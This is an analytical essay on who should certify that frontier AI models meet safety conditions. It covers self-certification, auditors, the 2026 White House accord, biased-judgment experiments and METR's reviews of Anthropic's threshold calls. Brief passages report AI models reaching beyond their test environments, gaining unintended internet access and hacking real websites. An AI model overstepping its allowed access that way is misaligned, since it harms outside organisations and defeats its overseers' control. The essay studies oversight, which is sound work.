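# Who should certify that AI safety conditions have been met

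## What it means to certify an AI safety condition, and who does it now

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to hold a model back until it meets certain safety requirements. Each such requirement is a safety condition, which the developer must meet before training, using or releasing the model. Certification is a formal declaration that the developer has met the condition. Other people may rely on this declaration, including customers, investors and regulators, few of whom can test a model themselves.

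The developer, an outside organisation or a public authority can decide whether the condition holds, or several of them can share the work. The choice matters because the developer usually gains from a finding that it does. Regulators and manufacturers have faced the same choice over factory pollution, medical devices and aircraft, and there is a long record of the results, good and bad.

AI companies usually write their conditions into a safety framework, a published policy that sets out the company's thresholds and what it will do at each one. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a condition starts to apply or counts as broken. For example, a framework might require the company to add safeguards before releasing a model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two such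 policies.

### Five steps from a condition to a release

Suppose a developer's framework allows a model to be released only if its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests. Going from that condition to a release takes five steps, and a different party can be responsible for each one.

The first step is to write the condition precisely, because the sentence as it stands is too loose to test. Somebody must decide which requests count as dangerous, what counts as stopping one, and whether the test includes disguised requests, such as a question about nerve agents presented as a scene from a novel. These choices can decide the result before testing starts, since safeguards that stop nearly all blunt requests may stop far fewer disguised ones. The developer can write the condition, as can a legislature, a regulator or a standards body, where experts from industry and elsewhere agree on technical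 rules.

The next step is to gather evidence. For example, testers might send the model 500 dangerous requests and find that the safeguards stop 496 of them, or 99.2%. The testers might be the developer's own staff, a firm it has hired or a government laboratory. They also decide how hard to try, and a tester with two days will probably find fewer ways around the safeguards than an attacker with two months.

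The third step is judging whether the evidence satisfies the condition. The measured rate of 99.2% is above the required 99%, but 500 requests are only a sample. If the safeguards really stopped just 98.5% of dangerous requests, a test of this size would still produce four failures or fewer about 13% of the time. A stricter judge might require 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99%, which would allow no more than one failure in 500. That judge would reject a result with four failures, while a more lenient judge could accept it without misreading the evidence. Both judges also assume that the 500 requests resemble what real attackers will send, which nobody can know in advance.

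Somebody then declares the result, in a certificate, a letter to a regulator or a line in the document a company publishes with a new model. The person who declares the result may not be the one who judged it. For instance, an outside firm might give its judgment privately to the developer, which then announces the outcome in its own words. A declaration that the condition holds when it does not is a false certificate, whether the cause is dishonesty, bias or error.

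The last step is to act on the answer, either by releasing the model or by holding it back and repairing the safeguards. The developer makes this decision unless a law or contract gives someone else the power to block the release. If nobody else has that power, the developer can release the model even after a "no" and accept any embarrassment that follows.

### Three arrangements for judging

The three main arrangements differ in who decides whether the condition has been met. Under self-certification, the developer decides. Under third-party certification, an organisation separate from both the developer and the government decides. Under government review, a public authority examines the evidence and decides. All three have long been used in conformity assessment, the general name for procedures that show whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard or legal requirement.

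The arrangements are easy to confuse because outsiders often carry out some of the other steps. If the developer in the example hires a laboratory to send the 500 requests, then reads the results and decides that 496 is good enough, it is still self-certifying. The laboratory may improve the evidence, but the developer chose between the strict and lenient readings. Companies would also be self-certifying if the government carried out only the first step, by setting the figure at 99% in law, and left each company to decide whether it had reached that figure.

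Mixed arrangements are also common. A government might approve a list of certifiers, let the developer choose and pay one, leave the judgment to that certifier, and keep the power to block a release. Calling this "independent certification" would be accurate, but it would hide who chose the certifier and who paid, the two facts most likely to affect the certifier's decision.

### What a "yes" is worth

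A favourable answer spares a developer an expensive delay. Suppose the model in the example would earn $20 million a week, and improving the safeguards enough to satisfy the strict judge would take ten weeks. The lenient reading is then worth $200 million in sales, not counting customers the developer would have lost to competitors during the delay.

The real sums are larger. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Investors paying those prices expect a steady supply of new models, and a failed safety condition can interrupt that supply.

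Developers also have reasons to want the answer to be correct. A dangerous release can bring lawsuits and lost trust, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of both legal claims and, as Basu noted, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions." These interests discourage careless approval, though probably less than they might, because revenue from a release arrives within weeks, while any harm may come much later or never, and may fall mostly on people outside the company.

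### The White House accord

In the United States, no federal body decides whether a developer may release a model. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

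The most prominent statement of who should check what is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), explains that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Reports from December name SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. The signing followed a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

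The text itself, under the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is short. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced much of it. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and it commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
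2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same question from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

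The accord gives outsiders a fairly small part in the five steps. The external auditor judges whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. In the invented example, an auditor could confirm that the safeguards run on every request and that staff investigate each failure without deciding whether 496 out of 500 is enough. None of the four layers makes a release depend on the auditor's judgment. The board committee can press for repairs, and its members may be independent of management, but they are still directors of the company that wants to release the model.

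The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters that the models were very complex and that it was hard for someone to come in from outside and examine them, although the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing that. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

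Soon after the signing, Trump set up an AI task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its leaders met the six companies on 3 December, two months after the signing, and agreed on a timetable. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), thought this "adds heft to the agreement." Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the commitments from the White House's own statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to convene the independent board committee to review compliance. The roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity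 and biosecurity, and the consequences of missing a date remain unclear, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

Each company must hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards for its controls are due, so the two sides may have to agree on the scope of the work before the standards exist. As Stan observed, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every dated commitment, including the board meeting, before any outsider reports a finding.

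It is also unclear who will count as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might accept a narrow scope and review controls it had helped design, and customers might read its favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance (accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial) and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the gap is plain from the wording of the third layer.

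A possible definition already existed. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had endorsed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside assessors who work inside AI companies. It sets three minimum conditions for independence: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. The second condition would rule out the evaluator in Desai's example if its design work had been a significant contract. None of the three would stop a developer from choosing its evaluator or paying it a fee.

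### What the law requires

Some duties have legal force. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, and their developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of frontier models. The table covers only who decides whether a model meets its safety condition.

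| Law or code | Who decides | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | The developer, though the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model afterwards | Duties apply from 2 August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, using risk criteria from its own framework; in most cases independent outside evaluators must also test the model | Published July 2025 |
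| California SB 53 | The developer, using its own published framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, using its own published framework | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

All four leave the first judgment with the developer. In the two American states, the developer also writes the condition, because the law requires it to publish a framework but lets it choose the thresholds. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer in California must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it need not have used any. A developer that signs the EU's Code must normally bring in outsiders to gather part of the evidence, but it still weighs their results with its own and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer with 496 stopped requests out of 500 had signed the Code, an outside evaluator might well have run the test, but the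 developer would still choose between the strict reading and the lenient one.

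## How a stake in the answer changes the judgment

A false certificate can come from a lie, an honest mistake, or a sincere judgment biased by an interest in the answer. Suppose a developer's safeguards must stop 99% of dangerous requests. If they stopped 480 of 500 test requests and an employee records 496, the certificate is a lie. If they did stop 496, but only because the testers happened to pick easy requests, the mistake is honest. Honest mistakes occur in both directions, so they will also hold back some safe models.

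Sincere bias is harder to spot. An employee looks at the figure of 496, knows a launch is waiting, and finds the case for the lenient reading more convincing than she would if she worked for a competitor. She believes the certificate when she signs it. This is motivated judgment, which is judgment pulled towards the answer that benefits the person making it.

All three certificates look the same to an outsider. A larger test reduces honest error, and the threat of punishment can discourage lying. It is much less clear how punishment affects someone who thinks she is telling the truth.

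### When a lie pays

Economists usually treat lying as a calculation. For somebody who cares only about the expected result, a deliberate falsehood pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain from lying, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, including fines, damages and lost business. In the earlier example a favourable answer was worth $200 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $2 billion before lying becomes a losing bet. If better inspection raises that chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $400 million is enough.

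People may need more deterrence than the formula suggests. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that an accountant who reports a problem immediately loses income and disappoints colleagues, while the penalty for staying quiet is distant and may never come. People tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a smaller, certain one.

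The formula does not describe an employee who believes her own certificate. She doesn't think she has committed fraud, so she doesn't expect to be punished for it, even if the penalty doubles. A penalty for being wrong, whatever she believed, might do more, since she could lower her risk of error by ordering another test or leaving a wider margin. But it would remove the bias only if people who want to be accurate can set their interests aside, and several experiments suggest that they find this difficult.

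### One case file, two readings

The best-known of these experiments use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Researchers give two people the same file and assign one to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each then guesses how much a judge who had also read the file awarded. *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) summarised an early version with 160 students. The plaintiffs guessed $38,953 on average and the defendants $24,426. The gap was wider when the researchers asked what settlement a neutral third party would think fair, with plaintiffs averaging $37,028 and defendants $19,318. The students earned a small reward for predicting the award accurately, so they had a reason not to exaggerate.

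Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes a later experiment that tested this by varying when people learned which side they were on. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the 27-page file. Others read the file and guessed the award first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to change an unslanted estimate they had already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start did fail to settle more often.

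That result has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Knowing the roles early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs the new data against the original finding, gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, because the effect was in the same direction and was accounted for by biased weighing of legal arguments. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, at least for learning one's role early.

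Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce the bias. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In the team's earlier work, telling participants about the bias had made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

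Listing the weaknesses in one's own position has limits as a remedy for bias. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested it on 468 law students and found that it reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their views of a fair settlement. They also noted that other researchers had failed to reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers in real cases, possibly because those lawyers had more invested in the outcome. A safety judgment usually involves both a prediction, such as how many attacks will succeed, and a view about how many are acceptable. A developer's staff might correct their prediction by listing the reasons their model could be unsafe, and still be too lenient about what is acceptable.

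Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. Chao and colleagues cite a survey of 481 American litigators, each of whom named a minimum goal for a pending case. The median lawyer estimated a 70% chance of reaching that goal, but only 56% of the lawyers reached it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since the lawyers may have chosen cases they already believed in.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) avoided that difficulty by assigning the sides at random. Spamann had 391 law students argue a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, most with 40 minutes or less to prepare and argue. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it. In some classes Spamann reminded half the students that he now wanted the opinion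 of "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this slant. It remains after people have given up the role and no longer have a reason to want their side to win, so it may come from building a case rather than from wanting a particular answer. If so, removing financial incentives is not a sufficient remedy, because an employee who has spent months preparing the argument that a model is safe will judge that argument poorly even if she has no shares or bonus.

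### Auditors and the people who hire them

Financial auditing is closer to certification than a lawsuit is, because an auditor's job is to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half were asked to imagine that they had been hired by an investor thinking of buying into the company. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

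The difference is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037), and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the conditions made bias harder to find. The client was imaginary, no money was at stake, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and several worried that its fate reflected badly on them. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, provides evidence from real audits.

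In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to. They put 112 people into groups of four, a buyer and a seller each with an agent, to negotiate the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters a valuation that was meant to be as impartial as possible, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's. The experts valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations were on average $4.2 million below the experts'.

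The form of payment made no significant difference. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for further business from the client, but the gap between the two sides appeared in all three groups. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and how well they knew their clients had no significant effect. With only 56 agents in each experiment, split six ways, these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pay may still matter, but a flat fee was not enough to make agents impartial. The agents on flat fees already met one of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independence, that no payment should depend on an evaluator's findings. An evaluator who never advises the client should be more impartial than these agents, though the professional auditors favoured the company even though they had no advisory role.

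These experiments are only indirect evidence about severe penalties. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that none of their participants faced punishment for fraud, and some scholars argue that the threat of lawsuits balances the pressure from clients. Offering participants a few dollars for accuracy is a weak test of that argument. Stark and Milyavsky describe a stronger test, in which students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers could earn €100 for an accurate prediction, but the reward did not reduce their bias. A penalty large enough to ruin a company might work better, though the people facing it would still not think they needed correcting.

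### How small concessions grow

Bias can also develop into lying. In a 2006 paper, Moore and colleagues used the term "moral seduction" for the way auditors come to slant their conclusions without noticing the pressure on them. In their example, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. A year later the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets it pass because objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are hiding what they have done.

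On this account, the threat of punishment may come too late, because auditors start to fear it only once they have something to hide, and then it gives them a reason to keep hiding it. Investigators may also look for the wrong evidence. At hearings on auditor independence in 2000, American regulators wanted a memo or email that would prove corrupt intent, but a sincerely biased auditor has no reason to write one.

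Parts of moral seduction theory have weak support. According to the paper, the evidence that hiring and firing decisions reduce audit quality is indirect, and the evidence on consulting fees is disputed. The paper also predicted that people would more readily approve someone else's slanted figures than produce their own. The later experiment with professional auditors varied whether they made their own valuation before or after judging the company's, and the order had no significant effect.

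One proposed remedy is to make auditors answer to people whose respect they need and whose views they cannot easily guess, since this encourages self-criticism. Arthur Andersen had an internal group that was supposed to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled its advice on Enron. The internal safety teams that AI companies promised in the White House accord could face the same problem if executives can overrule them.

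### A model of a false certificate

A simple mathematical model shows how much bias in the judgment can matter. Let r be the true risk and t the limit. In the safeguards example, r is the number of dangerous requests per 1,000 that get through, and the 99% condition sets t at 10. Suppose r is 12, so the AI model should fail.

The judge sees only an estimate from a test. The estimate equals r plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation s. A judge with a stake in the answer treats the estimate as if it were lower by some amount b, the lean. The model passes if the estimate minus b is no higher than t, and the probability of that is

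Φ((t + b − r)/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre.

If s is 2 requests per thousand, roughly the sampling error from a test of 3,000 requests, an impartial judge (b = 0) passes the unsafe model with probability Φ(−1), or 16%. A judge with b = 2 lowers the estimate by only two requests per thousand, but passes the unsafe model with probability Φ(0), or 50%, about three times as often.

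The leans in the experiments were smaller than that. Raising an approval rate from 21% to 29%, as in the study of professional auditors, takes a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The private valuations of the buyers' and sellers' agents were about 0.6 standard deviations on either side of their midpoint. With s = 2, leans of those sizes would raise the chance of a false certificate from 16% to about 23% and 34% respectively. The conversion is rough because differences of opinion among people are not the same as errors in a safety test.

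It would be hard to identify a biased judge from a single case, because an impartial judge makes the same mistake about one time in six. The bias shows up only over many certificates, and only if someone can find out what the true risks were.

### Shopping for a certifier

False certificates can also become common when every certifier is impartial. Certifier shopping means choosing among certifiers to find one likely to give a favourable answer. Suppose the developer hires four, each with a 16% chance of passing the unsafe model, and their errors are independent. The chance that all four refuse is 0.84⁴, so the chance that at least one passes the model is

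1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 50%

If the developer can keep the refusals private and publish the one favourable report, it gains as much as it would from a single judge who leans by 2, even though nobody has lied and none of the certifiers is biased. A developer that certifies itself can do the same by running its own test four times and reporting only the best result.

Hiding the refusals causes the damage. If all four opinions were visible, a judge could average them. The average of four independent estimates has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 2 for a single estimate, and a judge using it would pass the unsafe model only 2.3% of the time.

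However, certifiers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Certifiers may use the same published test questions or all overlook the same kind of disguised request. If their errors are perfectly correlated, they all give the same answer, and shopping leaves the chance of a false certificate at 16%. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the four passes the model is about 37%. Correlation therefore makes shopping less useful to the developer, but it also makes agreement among certifiers less reassuring. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging the four estimates reduces the chance of a false certificate only to about 10%.

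Shopping can also create bias. Moore and colleagues' 2006 paper cites evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives an auditor a reason to avoid writing one. If each of the four certifiers leans by 1 toward passing to keep its customers, each passes the unsafe model 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one passes it rises to 77%.

### Vague conditions and noisy evidence

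So far the lean has been a fixed number, but a judge can probably lean further when the evidence is weaker. Nobody can sincerely argue that 450 out of 500 is 99%, but 494 out of 500 is close enough to argue about. The table assumes the lean is always half of s, which is within the range of the experiments. As before, the true risk is 12 and the limit is 10.

| Standard deviation of the estimate (s) | Approximate size of test | False certificates, impartial judge | False certificates, leaning judge |
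|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47,000 requests | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 12,000 requests | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 3,000 requests | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 740 requests | 31% | 50% |

The judge's bias adds 19 percentage points to an already high error rate with the smallest test, but hardly matters with the largest. Good evidence therefore protects against bias as well as honest error, although a bigger test reduces only sampling error and does not make the requests more like those of real attackers.

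Vague wording has the same effect as noisy evidence. In the formula, t and b appear only as a sum, so misreading a limit of 10 as 12 produces exactly as many false certificates as leaning by 2 on the evidence. A limit of 10 per 1,000 on an agreed set of requests is hard to misread. A rule against releasing a model that gives "real help" to someone making a biological weapon is much easier to stretch, because the judge must decide how much help is real, and larger samples cannot settle that. A judge can also lean a long way without misreporting any results when the evidence is largely opinion, sometimes from people who work for the developer, as when Anthropic surveyed its own staff about a model's research ability.

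## AI developers judging their own thresholds

In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research. A model with that ability might speed up AI development so much that people couldn't respond to the dangers in time. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". This judgment was based mainly on the opinions of the company's own staff.

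### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic once relied on tests with fixed pass marks, but its models now passed most of them. One test measured how much a model could speed up a piece of code. A 300-fold speedup was meant to represent 40 hours of human work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold, as the AI training firm SmarterX pointed out. Because such tests could no longer rule out the danger, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees instead.

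The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered differently and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. Four of them moved to the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

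These details come from the *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic had shown METR unpublished material about the survey. Anthropic told METR that the fifth respondent "was clearly answering something different", but METR thought it inaccurate to count a missing answer as a "no". METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

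The answer scale was a bigger problem. An employee who put the chance at 45% would tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result is compatible with a risk far above "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. Anthropic also claimed more in its executive summary than the survey could support. It described the model there as "far from" being able to automate research, but in the detailed section it claimed only that the model was not at "or very close to" that point.

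METR had smaller complaints about the wording. The survey's title included the safety level at stake, and its first line said that Anthropic would use employees' answers to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have nudged employees towards answers that made the model look less capable.

METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to expect that these follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them. But following up only with people who gave one answer can change a result even without pressure. Suppose all 16 people were so unsure that each answered by tossing a coin. About eight would say the model could replace a researcher. If the company asked only those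 eight again, about four would repeat their answer, halving the number of warnings even though nobody had learned anything. If it asked all 16 again, there would still be about eight warnings.

METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI affects their work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Such misjudgment makes the answers from Anthropic's staff weak evidence in either direction, and the same 16 employees reported productivity gains ranging from 30% to 700%. The trial does not show that they underestimated the risk, because the programmers' error would make a model look more capable than it was.

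Even a correct finding that the model could not fully replace a researcher would have left part of the danger unaddressed. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Progress might then accelerate enormously.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown the limits of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. In a separate review of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations using it, METR (2026) again accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. Some of its confidence came from weeks of public use without a major incident.

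A certifier deciding before the release would have had the survey, some internal data and whatever tests it could run in time, but not those weeks or months of public use. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than it supports the way Anthropic reached it.

Mahajan made a similar complaint about a later model, Claude Opus 5, in an online forum post. Mahajan wrote that it roughly matched or beat the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on nearly every automated biology test. Anthropic had no time to study how much the model helped human participants. It still judged Opus 5 probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, partly because an early version had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan accepted the conclusion but called the reasoning "deeply flawed".

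### Just below a factor of two

By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for the pace of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

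In its next Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

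METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

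Those two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. A low risk is therefore no reason to think that a model has not crossed such a threshold. Anthropic did not misreport a number, since 1.97 is less than two, but it chose the interpretation under which the model had not crossed the threshold. A lenient judge would similarly accept 496 blocked requests out of 500 as proof of a 99% rate. Readers of the public version could not see how close the estimate was to two.

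METR published a larger study on the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on evidence that the public cannot check, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

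Cotra concluded from this study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether that is right depends partly on how one reads the policy. Cotra reads it as requiring that total progress double and that AI plausibly be the cause. It could also be read as requiring that AI's own contribution reach a factor of two. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so if progress has doubled, AI contributed a factor of about 1.7 (2 raised to the power 0.8), which is too little on the second reading. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. Anthropic's public statement in August seems closer to the second reading, because it compared the company's research with the same research done without AI.

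The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. METR instead used the 19 months up to October 2025 and warned that progress in that period may have been unusually slow. A faster baseline would lower the ratio.

Other estimates measure something else. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, METR's Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, but noted that others at METR disagreed. In informal polls that October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

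| Estimate | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public version (August) | Research speed compared with no AI help | Below 2 |
| Anthropic, private version | Overall acceleration | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR, from figures in the private version | Acceleration implied by one indicator | 1.97 |
| METR (November) | Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 |
| METR (November) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 |
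| Lifland and colleagues | The part of that pace due to AI | 1.7 |
| Kwa | Output of each researcher, from coding agents alone | Above 2 |
| Anthropic staff polls (October) | Speed of their own work | About 12 |

A large gain for each researcher can produce a much smaller gain for the company, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Cotra roughly estimates that if only methods advance faster, they must advance two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because models also improve through more computing power. If researchers' labour and experimental computing power matter equally in finding better methods, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. The numbers are uncertain, but they show why a developer could sincerely report either a twofold or a tenfold speedup, depending on whether it measures overall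 progress or researchers' labour. A threshold that does not specify the measure leaves that choice to the company.

Cotra reported that by early November Anthropic had told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a more cautious statement than the one in August. Some of the difference may reflect newer evidence. The company also had more reason to mention bad news in a prospectus than in a Risk Report, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while readers of a Risk Report usually can't sue over a misleading report.

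### What other developers have done

Anthropic dominates this evidence largely because it publishes so much, so ranking developers by their known errors would reward those that hide them. Its August report ran to 186 pages, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company disclosed a gap in its safeguards and corrected its February report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. Mowshowitz still came away with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, having expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them.

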